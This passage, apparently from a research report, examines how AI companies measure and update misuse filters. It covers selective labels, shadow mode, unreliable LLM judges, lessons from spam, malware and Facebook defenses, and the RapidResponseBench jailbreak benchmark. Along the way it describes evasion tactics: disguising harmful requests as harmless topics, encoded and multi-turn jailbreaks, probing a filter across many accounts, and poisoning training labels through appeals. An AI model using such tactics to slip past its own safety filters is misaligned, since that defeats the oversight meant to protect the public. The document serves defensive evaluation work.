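Sampling more heavily where misses are likely requires fewer labels. The filter gives every exchange a score, and many misses probably fall just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges contain eight of the ten misses. If a reviewer labels a random 5,000 of these exchanges without error, they will find two misses on average. Each labeled exchange represents four in that band, so finding two gives an estimate of eight. The company also gets two examples for retraining the filter, which a random sample of 10,000 would almost never provide.

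If the company spends its other 5,000 labels on the remaining 979,410 exchanges and finds no misuse, the upper bound from the rule of three is still about 590 misses, nearly twice the bound from the simple random sample. Sampling by score finds more misses but leaves the company less certain about exchanges with low scores. Those may well include a skilled attacker's requests, because an attacker beats the filter by getting a low score. For example, an answer that refers to chemical reagents as food flavorings might score no higher than a recipe.

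To look for misuse that the filter missed, the company can check a signal the filter doesn't use, such as a different classifier's output or the account's history. It should also keep sampling exchanges at random and record each one's chance of selection so that it can weight the results correctly. Neither method gives a useful upper limit on how often the filter misses a determined attacker who behaves like an ordinary customer.

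### Labels that the filter prevents

The numbers are even more misleading if reviewers look only at flagged exchanges. In the example, they would find 90 cases of misuse, all of which the filter caught, so a naive calculation would give a recall of 100%.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. Nobody sees what the jailed defendants would have done, so the released ones are a biased sample for testing a new way of predicting risk. Medicine has dealt for longer with a closely related problem, verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy.

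Misuse filters leave labels missing for many of the exchanges they pass and uncertain for some of those they block. Reviewers usually don't check the exchanges that pass. They do check the blocked ones, but the block cuts off the conversation that might have shown what the user wanted. Someone who asks how a virus spreads between cells might go on to ask about antiviral drugs, or about making the virus more transmissible. If the filter stops the first question, the reviewer has to guess where the user was heading.

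Researchers often handle missing labels by giving extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear that people always decide them the same way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that decision-makers may act on information missing from the records, in which case its methods give only a range for how well an alternative rule would perform. A single figure requires assuming that the recorded data account for which cases have labels, and that no kind of case is certain to be labeled or certain not to be.

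An AI company can meet the first assumption more easily than a court can, because it can store everything its filter used to reach a decision. The second assumption is harder for the company to meet. A judge might release one of two similar defendants and detain the other, but a filter with a fixed threshold blocks every exchange that scores above it, so the company never observes what would have followed.

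The company could collect the missing observations by letting a small random share of flagged exchanges continue. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses variation that already exists, comparing decisions by judges who differ in how readily they release people. Allowing a few extra harmful answers may be acceptable for spam, but it isn't for biological weapons. Switching to a less capable model is a partial substitute, because the conversation continues and reviewers can read the user's next messages. But users may respond differently to a weaker answer, so reviewers still can't tell exactly what would have happened without the filter.

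### Comparing an old and a new rule

A company that wants to replace a filter can leave the old one active, run the new one in shadow mode on the same traffic, and label only the exchanges on which they disagree. It doesn't need to know how many attacks both filters miss. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules flag | 85 | 355 | 440 |
| Only the old rule flags | 5 | 145 | 150 |
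| Only the new rule flags | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| Neither rule flags | 3 | 999,307 | 999,310 |

The company knows the totals from its records and needs labels for only the 250 exchanges in the middle two rows. The other rows add the same counts to both rules, so they don't affect the difference. The new rule catches two more attacks (7 − 5) and wrongly flags 52 fewer harmless exchanges (145 − 93).

The evidence that the new rule reduces false positives is convincing. If the two rules were equally prone to false positives, a gap as wide as 145 to 93 would occur about once in a thousand trials. The evidence that it catches more attacks is weak, because a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur by chance about three times in four. The company can reasonably say that the new rule is less disruptive, but it would need many more cases of real misuse on which the rules disagree to say that it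 is safer.

Reviewers' mistakes can also reverse the result. With the same 95% accuracy, reviewers will on average label 12 of the old rule's 150 exchanges as misuse and 11.3 of the new rule's 100, so the old rule will seem to catch slightly more attacks. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each rule's count recovers the true counts of 5 and 7. But reviewers may not be equally accurate for both rules, especially if the new rule targets an unfamiliar type of attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines this problem for comparisons between models, where correcting the estimates with a shared calibration can rank the models in the wrong order.

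The main difficulty in such comparisons is that the data come from the decision system the evaluator wants to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Here, the old rule shapes the traffic in several ways.

Reviewers have less evidence about exchanges that only the old rule flags, because the old rule blocked them. For exchanges that only the new rule flags, reviewers can read the full answer and what the user asked next. They may therefore recognize misuse more often in this second group, for reasons unrelated to either rule's quality. If the new rule scores answers, it also has nothing to score when the old rule blocked the request before the model wrote anything.

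The old rule also affects which attacks appear in the traffic. Attackers who know what it blocks have moved to methods it misses, and a new rule aimed at those methods will seem to work well until they move again. Other attackers have given up, so shadow mode won't reveal whether the new rule misses their old methods. The company should therefore run both rules on a stored set of past attacks. For blocked requests, it can also generate the missing answers on an isolated copy of the model and give them to the new rule and the reviewers, although this can't show how the user would have replied.

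### Where labels come from

Expert reviewers can follow technical detail and judge whether an answer would help an attacker. But their time is expensive, and even careful experts may disagree about requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. One may call a question about viral transmission harmless because most people who ask it are students, while another may call it misuse because the answer would help the few who are attackers. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that human reviewers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. A company has to write that procedure and decide whether a label describes the user's intent, the danger of the content or a breach of its policy.

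The choice of what labels describe can change the results more than any statistical correction. Suppose 200 of the 500 harmless exchanges flagged fall within the safety margin, which the company blocks on purpose. If labels describe the user's intent, precision is 15%, which reflects the burden on harmless users. If they describe whether the classifier followed its policy, 290 of the 590 flags are correct and precision is 49%.

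User appeals are easy to collect and come from people with a direct interest in the result, but nobody appeals a silent block or a harmful answer that got through. The number of appeals is also a poor measure of the number of false positives. Fifty appeals could mean that 500 users were wrongly blocked and 10% appealed, or that 5,000 were wrongly blocked and 1% appealed. Attackers can also appeal, and they have reason to pose as researchers.

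Language models can label far more exchanges than people can, and more cheaply, so companies have good reason to use them when misuse is rare. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also often disagreed about the same answer. Model judges are therefore weak on ambiguous professional requests, where human experts are also likely to disagree.

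Wording can also change a judge's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, raised one judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points by changing the style of the answers in a test set. When they attacked the judges directly, some judges passed every harmful answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested several judges on safety questions in Chinese. After researchers rewrote the questions, conflict with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and harm category. Models helped produce the reference labels and experts audited samples of them, so some of the conflicts may be due to mistakes in the labels.

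*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most discouraging results of these studies. The researchers attacked four openly available models with five methods and used an automated judge to select answers that seemed harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of those answers and found 1,437 harmful, so the judge's precision was about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages beside these counts.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of the answers, performed only slightly better than chance on average.

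That result probably makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. One judge had already marked every answer in the set as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the easy refusals were gone. Because of this selection, the study also can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, which is the selective labels problem again. But a company that searches its logs for likely misses creates much the same conditions. If it runs a judge over a million exchanges and reads the ones with the highest scores, it will collect the judge's worst false positives along with any real misuse.

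Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. On some types of request, the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on answers that all the others had misjudged. So agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is right, and a company needs human labels from the same kind of traffic to learn how far to trust a judge.

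Synthetic tests avoid the labeling problem because whoever writes a request already knows whether it is harmful. They can measure recall on those requests but not on live misuse, since real attackers may ask for different things in different ways. Axelsson described the same weakness in an evaluation that used simulated traffic to test intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms didn't rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. A synthetic test of an AI filter therefore needs unfamiliar harmless requests as well as unfamiliar attacks.

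### Labels that change and labels that attackers supply

A label can be out of date by the time a company uses it. An exchange that looked innocent may become evidence of misuse when the same account asks for the next step a month later. Recall measured the day after the traffic arrives will tend to be too high, because some of the misuse the classifier missed hasn't been discovered yet.

Waiting helps only if the labels eventually stop changing. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' security products. For more than a year, they collected daily verdicts from 65 of these products on 14,423 files that were new to the service. Over half of the verdict changes reversed the next day. Only about 9% of files had no verdict changes from any product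 between day 50 and the end of the study.

Engine updates caused most of the changes in verdicts, but about 15% seem to have come from engines that changed their verdict without an update. Requiring a minimum number of engines to agree made the labels more stable. However, some engines' verdicts were strongly correlated, so ten matching verdicts were weaker evidence than ten independent ones would have been. Although verdicts changed over time, 104 of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed had used verdicts from a single day.

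A language-model judge's labels can also change when its provider updates it, or when it answers the same question differently the second time. A company can guard against this by storing the date, the judge's version and the policy's version with every label, and by regularly relabeling one fixed set of exchanges. If the results for the fixed set shift, the judge or the policy has changed, and an apparent drop in the filter's precision may not be real.

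Attackers can also corrupt the data that a filter learns from. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. They wrote spam containing large numbers of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treated the words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. More careful labeling wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the messages really were spam and were labeled correctly.

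An attacker could try the same thing on an AI filter by writing plainly harmful requests in the language of biology coursework. If the company retrained the filter on these requests, it might start blocking students, whose complaints would pressure the company to loosen it. More directly, the attacker could use many accounts to appeal correct blocks, hoping the company adds the blocked requests to its harmless examples.

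To limit both, a company can cap how much any one account contributes to the training data and have trusted reviewers check appeals before using them as labels. It can also keep a test set that user feedback never enters. It can then train the filter with and without each new batch of data, and reject the batch if it worsens the results on that set. The test set has to include ordinary harmless requests, because the SpamBayes attack made the filter misclassify legitimate mail.

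## How attackers adapt to a filter: theory and evidence from spam, malware and fraud

Neither stored data nor shadow mode shows how attackers respond to a block. Computer scientists have modeled that response since the early 2000s, usually with spam as the example, and their models explain why a filter's accuracy can collapse soon after it starts blocking. How fast this happens with real attackers is harder to establish. The best long-term measurements come from malware collections, which mix deliberate evasion with ordinary change.

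### A spam filter and a spammer who knows it

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled filtering as a game between Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains utility from each correct decision, loses utility from each mistake and may also lose some for the information it uses. Adversary gains utility when a malicious message gets through but loses some for every change it makes to the message. Harmless messages stay unchanged.

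The classifier moves first and learns from undisguised messages. The adversary then looks for the smallest change that will get each malicious message through. Suppose the filter scores a message by adding up points for its words, and a spam message scores six points above the threshold. If each innocent word lowers the score by 1.5 points, adding four is enough. The adversary makes the change only if it loses less by doing so than it gains by getting the message through. A spammer, for example, won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

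In the third move, Classifier allows for the disguise. When it sees a message *x*′, it considers every spam message *x* that Adversary would have turned into *x*′ or left alone as *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*(seeing *x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam)

A message that sits just below the old threshold and contains the very words a spammer would add now looks suspicious.

The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, using a program to simulate the spammer. The program could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

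| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not applicable |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message got all of them past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter reduced the number of missed spam messages to its level before the attack and blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two before. Replacing words with synonyms got fewer spam messages past the ordinary filter, but the adjusted filter reversed less of the effect, probably because a synonym removes a suspicious word that an added word would leave in place.

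This recovery is a best case, because the adjusted filter was given the spammer's exact method, costs and gains, and the spammer assumed that the filter wouldn't adjust. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the added-words version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammers dropped them. The filter then retrained on messages without those words, which made them safe to use again. A company that retrains only on the latest attacks risks the same cycle, so it should keep older attacks in its training data.

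### When the rule is public

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change their behavior to get a better decision, such as applicants to a school. A player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant sees it and can change the facts that Jury will look at. Jury scores a point when the decision matches what Contestant deserved before making any changes. Contestant scores +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, and loses points for making changes, so Contestant will give up anything less than 2 points to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

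One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well, and parents will buy up to 40 books to win a place (the figures are invented). If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every family with at least 60 books can qualify. If it publishes a cutoff of 140, only families that already had at least 100 can reach it, so the school admits the children who will do well.

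This solution works when the cost of a change depends only on the value of the starting point and the value of the end point, as it does with books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. But they measure success only by correct decisions, ignoring the useless books, up to 40 per family, that some deserving families had to buy to reach the higher cutoff. A stricter misuse filter has a similar drawback if biologists have to spend time making ordinary questions look harmless.

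For more general costs, the same researchers proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A follow-up, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), shows that under a similar conjecture, no efficient method can find even a local optimum in every case. A local optimum is a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a good filter for a particular service, but they make it unlikely that a company could calculate one filter in advance that allows for every reaction.

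Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a web link or phone number but can change the length of a review almost for free. Their filter beat a standard one even when spammers changed their reviews only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. As in the 2004 study, though, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond and did not observe real spammers reacting to either filter.

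### Which assumptions hold for AI misuse

As in these other fields, an AI company has to deploy a filter before attackers can test it and choose their response. Attackers are also limited in how much they can disguise a request, because they need an answer that is useful as well as unblocked. The two jailbreaks that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions are examples of this limit. A filter should therefore rely on features that an attacker can't change without spoiling the result. Attackers can easily reword a request, but the technical steps in a usable answer are harder to change, though attackers can still hide them behind code names.

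The assumption that both sides know the costs doesn't hold for language models. Nobody knows how much money and effort an attacker needs to spread a request over five accounts, and once a jailbreak's inventor publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The list of changes an attacker can make is also open-ended. In the 2004 experiment, the spammer could add words from a known vocabulary, but a person talking to a language model can switch languages, write a story or invent a cipher.

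Both models assume the attacker can see the whole filter. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In their model, the attacker must first learn about the filter. They give efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the simple spam filter does. Filters built on language models are more complicated, so these methods don't apply directly, but an attacker who gets a verdict after every request can still learn a good deal by trial and error.

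The models also differ in how they treat harmless users. Dalvi and colleagues assume that these users don't change their behavior, while Hardt and colleagues let everyone respond to the rule. The second assumption fits AI services better. A virologist whose question is blocked will often reword it, and the reworded question may look like an attacker's second attempt. A filter that treats signs of rewording as evidence of misuse could catch more attackers but also annoy more scientists. The spam experiment could not have shown this second effect.

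Payoffs also differ. Every spam message that got through in the 2004 experiment was worth the same 20 units. Someone seeking a weapon may need many correct answers in sequence, so a hundred isolated successes could be worth little compared with one universal jailbreak, a difference that average recall does not measure.

### Why shadow mode gives only a starting value

In these models, the attacker responds to the filter that makes the decisions. A new rule in shadow mode makes no decisions, so the attacker has no reason to respond to it.

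The spam experiment illustrates how misleading shadow-mode results can be. In shadow mode on undisguised mail, the ordinary filter would have flagged 387 of the 481 spam messages, a recall of 80%, along with two legitimate ones. An operator would have had good reason to turn on blocking, but after the simulated spammers responded, recall fell to zero. Real attackers know less and make more mistakes, so a fall to zero is unlikely, but the operator could not have predicted any decline from the shadow-mode data.

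Running a rule in shadow mode for longer doesn't solve the problem, because attackers have no more reason to react in the tenth week than in the first. Shadow mode still helps estimate how often the rule will flag harmless users as they behave now, but its recall estimate applies to the first hours of enforcement, before attackers adapt. Staged release can reveal more because it blocks some attackers, but it also gives them early notice. Someone with 50 accounts may find that two no longer get answers and use the other 48 to work out why.

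### How much faster updates help

Suppose a filter's recall is 90% in the first week and falls by 30% of its current value each week as attackers learn to avoid the filter. These figures are invented and ignore any change within a week. The table compares no updates, weekly updates that restore recall to 90%, and weekly updates that close half the gap to 90%.

| Week | No update | Full weekly recovery | Half weekly recovery |
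|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 90% | 77% |
| 3 | 44% | 90% | 72% |
| 4 | 31% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 57% | 90% | 77% |

With 100 attacks a week, the filter misses 172 over the four weeks without updates and 40 if weekly updates fully restore its recall. Weekly updates that restore half of the lost recall prevent most of the additional misses and keep average recall at about 77%. Updates that restore all of it but arrive every second week give about the same average, so in this example doubling how often updates arrive helps about as much as doubling the share of lost recall they restore.

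The 90% average is too high even under the example's own assumptions. If recall falls steadily during each week, a filter that starts every Monday at 90% ends the week at 63% and averages about 76%. Without updates, the four-week average would be about 48%.

An update is also unlikely to restore recall fully, because it can use only attacks that someone has found and labeled, and the ones that got through are the hardest to find. By the time engineers have collected enough examples, some attackers will have changed their methods again. The update may prompt the next change, in which case the weekly loss would depend on how often the company updates. The weekly loss could also shrink over time if clumsy attackers give up, or grow if only skilled ones remain. If an update restores recall by flagging more harmless traffic, it burdens other users.

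### Visible, silent and delayed blocks

An attacker learns most from a block that is immediate and obvious, because they can change one thing at a time and see which change gets the request through. Such a block also lets harmless users appeal, and their appeals give the company labels, although attackers can file false appeals too. Silent enforcement, which Anthropic used at first for one category of requests to Claude Fable 5, removes both the attacker's feedback and the appeals.

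The details of a classifier tend not to stay secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that they can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the classifier's decisions. How long secrecy lasts depends on whether the attacker can see the outcome. A spammer doesn't normally see a stranger's inbox and has to set up test accounts to check delivery. Someone using an AI model receives the answer directly, so if the service quietly gives them worse code, they can run it and find out. A wrong step in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to discover, so silent enforcement could stay hidden longer there, but an honest scientist who followed the procedure would get equally bad results.

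Delayed or batched enforcement is a middle course. The company records violations as they happen and acts on many accounts together some time later. An attacker who sends 20 differently worded requests learns the verdict on each one if the service blocks violations immediately. If the company instead bans the account a week later, the attacker learns only that at least one request was a problem. A banned user can still appeal, so the company eventually gets some labels. But by then the service has answered all 20 requests. Delay therefore suits spam or repeated low-level abuse better than requests about biological weapons, where one set of answers could do lasting harm.

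*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), a description of the site's defenses by its own engineers, reports that Facebook delayed some of its responses. It presents delayed and batched responses as an option when a decision doesn't have to be instant, not as a way to confuse attackers, and gives no results for them. Facebook did deliberately hide its blocking of messages from suspected phishers (people who trick others into revealing passwords). They could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not. This was meant to defeat the test messages that attackers use to check whether an attack still works.

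### Facebook's defenses in 2011

By March 2011, Facebook's system was running 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote. Stein and colleagues divide the contest with attackers into four phases: an attack runs unnoticed, the company detects it and builds a response, the response works, and the attacker notices and changes the attack. The attacker has the advantage in the first two phases and the company in the last two, so the company tries to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two.

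In one phishing attack on Facebook, attackers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook filtered the messages by their text and volume. The attackers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook responded with users' spam reports and with features based on IP addresses, which identify a device's connection to the internet. To get around those features, attackers had to use proxy services or networks of infected computers, which cost them far more than changing punctuation. Facebook's engineers report that this response ended the attack, though similar ones continued.

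They concluded that a feature's value depends on how hard it is for an attacker to change, as well as on how well it separates good from bad today. An obstacle that looks hard to get past may not be. When Facebook asked accounts infected with the Koobface malware to solve a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, the malware showed the puzzle to the computer's owner. It displayed a warning that the machine would shut down unless the owner solved the puzzle, then sent the solution to Facebook. Koobface solved these puzzles about as often as people did.

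Facebook's engineers put speed ahead of accuracy. They argue that a false positive rate of 2% today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a rate of 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In the only attack they publish a timeline for, the number of phishing messages grew quickly within a couple of hours as the attackers took over more accounts. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour, and the volume then fell.

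To respond at that speed, Facebook built a small programming language that let analysts define new features and load them into running classifiers after an automatic check for certain errors. Previously, engineers had to write, review and test code for each new feature and install it on thousands of machines. Counts of recent activity reached the classifiers within 10 to 15 milliseconds, and more complex summaries took between a few seconds and a day. To test whether a new model would slow the system or fail, Facebook ran it on a separate group of machines that received a copy of some live traffic.

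Facebook also partly addressed the weakness of shadow mode by keeping a small holdout group for some rules, in which the classifier ran but the company took no action. Engineers could then check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that the classifier flagged as unwanted. Because the rule was active for everyone else, attackers had a reason to change their methods, and some of those changes would appear in the holdout group too. A holdout therefore measures a rule's performance after attackers have begun to react. The drawback, as with letting a random share of flagged exchanges continue, is that some abuse gets through.

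The paper mainly describes a design. Its engineers believed the system helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet, but the paper includes no comparison to support this, and no figures for how long a typical rule lasted before attackers got around it. Facebook also had help from victims who reported spam. When someone asks an AI model for help with malware, the future victims aren't part of the conversation, so an AI company may take much longer to notice that its filter has stopped working.

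### Malware detectors tested in time order

Studies of Android malware give better numbers, because researchers can sort millions of stored apps by date and test how well an old detector classifies newer ones. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) trained three published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years. The full dataset had 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malicious.

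They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers mixed apps from all three years and split them at random into training and test sets, as many earlier studies had done, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they split the apps by date instead, the detectors averaged 0.58 and 0.32 over the two test years. A random split makes the task too easy because malware comes in families of similar programs, and the training set will usually include relatives of the programs in the test set. In real use, a detector has to catch malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

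Most of the decline came from missed malware. Without updates, DREBIN averaged 0.75 precision and 0.48 recall over the two years, and MaMaDroid averaged 0.77 and 0.20. A team that checked only whether its alerts were correct would have thought the detector passable while it missed most of the malware.

The study also warns that if harmful and harmless examples come from different periods, a detector may learn to recognize the period. For example, malware collected before an Android feature existed can't contain that feature, so a detector trained on old malware and newer harmless apps may treat the feature as a sign of safety. A misuse filter could make the same mistake if its harmful examples came from this year's testers and its harmless ones from chat logs several years old.

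The researchers then tried to slow the decline by retraining the detectors every month. In some versions, they reduced the labeling work by labeling only the apps the detector was least certain about. The table gives the average F1 score over the two years.

| Apps labeled over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
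| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, labeling a well-chosen 1% of the apps brought more than half the benefit of labeling all of them. But even monthly retraining on every app left both detectors well short of their scores on the random split. The comparison isn't exact, because the random split was unrealistically easy, but it doesn't support the assumption that each update fully restores a filter. The extended version of the study, also called *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise concludes that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

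Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, looked for a better way to choose which apps to label. In their data, the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They used about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, trained a detector on the first year, then updated it every month and tested it on the following month.

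Their method first trains a model to represent apps as points, with similar apps close together. Malware from the same family should be nearly in the same place, different malware families should be fairly close, and harmless apps should be far from all of them. When a new app doesn't fit the pattern of the apps near it, the system sends it to an analyst. Each month the detector continues training from its previous state. The researchers suspect this works better than starting again because recent labels are few and the many old ones would otherwise outweigh them.

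A detector that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over the seven years. With 200 apps labeled each month, the best earlier method missed 14% and Chen and colleagues' method missed 9%, with false alarms on about 0.5% of harmless apps. The best earlier method also missed more than 20% in nine of the months. Chen and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to labeling apps from the malware family that was causing the most misses, which the earlier method had not selected.

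The results were worse on about 100,000 newer apps, from 2019 to 2021. The new method still missed 28% of malware with 200 labels a month and 21% with 400. Earlier methods did even worse. So the same update schedule can keep the miss rate below 10% in one period but let it exceed 25% in another.

Both studies also assume better labels than a company would have. They used antivirus verdicts that had been given time to settle, while a company updating its filter this month has to use this month's verdicts. Malicious examples were also more common in the data Chen and colleagues used, where 200 labels covered about 5% of an average month's apps and a random 200 would have included about 20 malicious ones. On the invented AI service from the earlier sections, a random 200 exchanges would include 0.02 cases of misuse on average, so choosing what to label matters even more there. Letting the detector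 label its own training data does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues note that one earlier system tried this and that later work found it quickly corrupted itself.

### Telling evasion from ordinary drift

A malware detector can lose accuracy because criminals disguise their programs to avoid it, because criminals find a new way to make money, or because harmless apps change with each release. Chen and colleagues list all three causes but don't measure them separately, and Pendlebury and colleagues treat the whole decline as drift.

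Little of the measured decline seems to have been a reaction to these particular detectors. The researchers ran them on stored apps that had already been released, so the malware writers couldn't have been responding to the results. They may have been avoiding commercial antivirus products that look for similar signs. The studies could therefore understate how fast a detector loses accuracy when attackers can test their work against it.

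The spam experiments have the opposite limitation. They include attackers' deliberate reactions to the filter but almost no other change, although Dalvi and colleagues did test a filter trained on one collection of email against another and found that it performed only slightly worse. Facebook faced both kinds of change on a live service, but the engineers don't separate them in their account. The evidence on fraud is thinner still. Dalvi and colleagues name fraud as a field where offenders learn to avoid whatever gave them away before, and the phishing attacks on Facebook are a form of it, but neither study measures how quickly fraudsters adapt.

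How a company should update its classifier depends on why its traffic is changing. Dalvi and colleagues observe that standard methods for handling drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. If people are asking about new subjects, retraining on recent traffic will usually help, and nobody will deliberately undo the improvement. If attackers are reacting to the classifier, each improvement gives them a reason to change tactics again, and the company may do better to change which features the classifier uses or how much attackers can learn from its blocks.

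A company could estimate the effects of drift and evasion by running two equally accurate rules from the same day, one blocking and one in shadow mode. Suppose that after a month the blocking rule's recall has fallen from 90% to 60% and the shadow rule's from 90% to 85%. Ordinary drift affects both rules, so drift probably accounts for about 5 points of the blocking rule's loss and evasion for the other 25. The rules would have to look for different signs, because a disguise that defeats one might otherwise defeat both. The company would also need good estimates of each rule's recall, which are hardest to get when misuse is rare.

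The timing of a decline is an easier clue to collect. A sudden fall a few days after a rule starts blocking suggests that attackers are reacting to it, especially if the new attacks keep the same goal and change only the features that the rule checks. A slow decline that began before enforcement suggests drift. Neither sign is conclusive, since a jailbreak published for unrelated reasons can also cause a sudden fall.

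## Experiments on updating language-model filters from observed attacks

Malware researchers could retrain a detector on hundreds of newly labeled programs a month, but a company that filters a language model may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak when it has to respond. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for that situation. Attackers had broken many published defenses soon after release, some within hours, so the researchers measured how well a company can repair a filter after seeing an attack, rather than looking for a filter that never fails.

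### The RapidResponseBench test

The benchmark covers six published jailbreak strategies. Some disguise the request by encoding it or placing it inside another task. Others make the model more likely to comply, for example by leading up to the request over several turns. The researchers ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to get examples for the update, and on another 100 to test the updated filter. They used a third set of 100 to test the filter on an unseen variant of each strategy, which might misspell words or use a different code. The variants represent the changes attackers make to a jailbreak after a company blocks it.

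The filter was Llama Guard 2, an openly available model from Meta that scores a request before the main model answers. It protected three models in turn, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open models Llama 3 and Mistral. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the filter and draw a harmful answer. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers counted refusals of harmless queries from WildChat.

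### Five ways to update a filter

All five update methods begin with a step that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one observed attack, summarizes how it works, and writes a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some failed, because the model lost the original strategy along the way. The five methods then use the observed and generated attacks, together with harmless queries, in different ways:

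- *Text patterns.* A language model writes a search pattern for each attack and gets up to five tries to make it match the attack but no known harmless query. The system blocks any prompt that fits any of the patterns.
- *Fine-tuning.* Engineers retrain the filter on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless queries. They then reset the threshold so that the system refuses as often as it did before.
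- *Embeddings.* Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless queries.
- *Examples in the prompt.* The filter itself stays the same, but each time it scores a request it also sees the five stored attacks most similar to it.
- *Defensive suffix.* The system adds a short reminder to the user's prompt, written by a language model to neutralize a similar attack.

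With one observed example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut attack success by 99.6% on the known strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. It also raised refusals of harmless queries less than the other methods did.

Text patterns did well on the known strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example, but lost much more of their effect on the variants. This is probably because a pattern matches characters, and a variant can change those by respelling or re-encoding a request while keeping the plan of attack. The check against harmless queries also favors narrow patterns. Fine-tuning can learn more general features of the attack because it starts from a model that already recognizes harmful requests in many wordings. Facebook's engineers had the same trouble with phishing filters that relied on message text.

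Much of fine-tuning's success came from the generated attacks. The average attack success rate over both test sets was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts per strategy. In the comparison without generated attacks, the researchers repeated the one observed example until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from the variety of examples rather than their number. Using the strongest model to write the attacks instead of the weakest reduced attack success by about 40%, though the decline was not steady across models. The defensive suffix beat both fine-tuning and text patterns when there were no generated attacks, but it barely improved when they were added.

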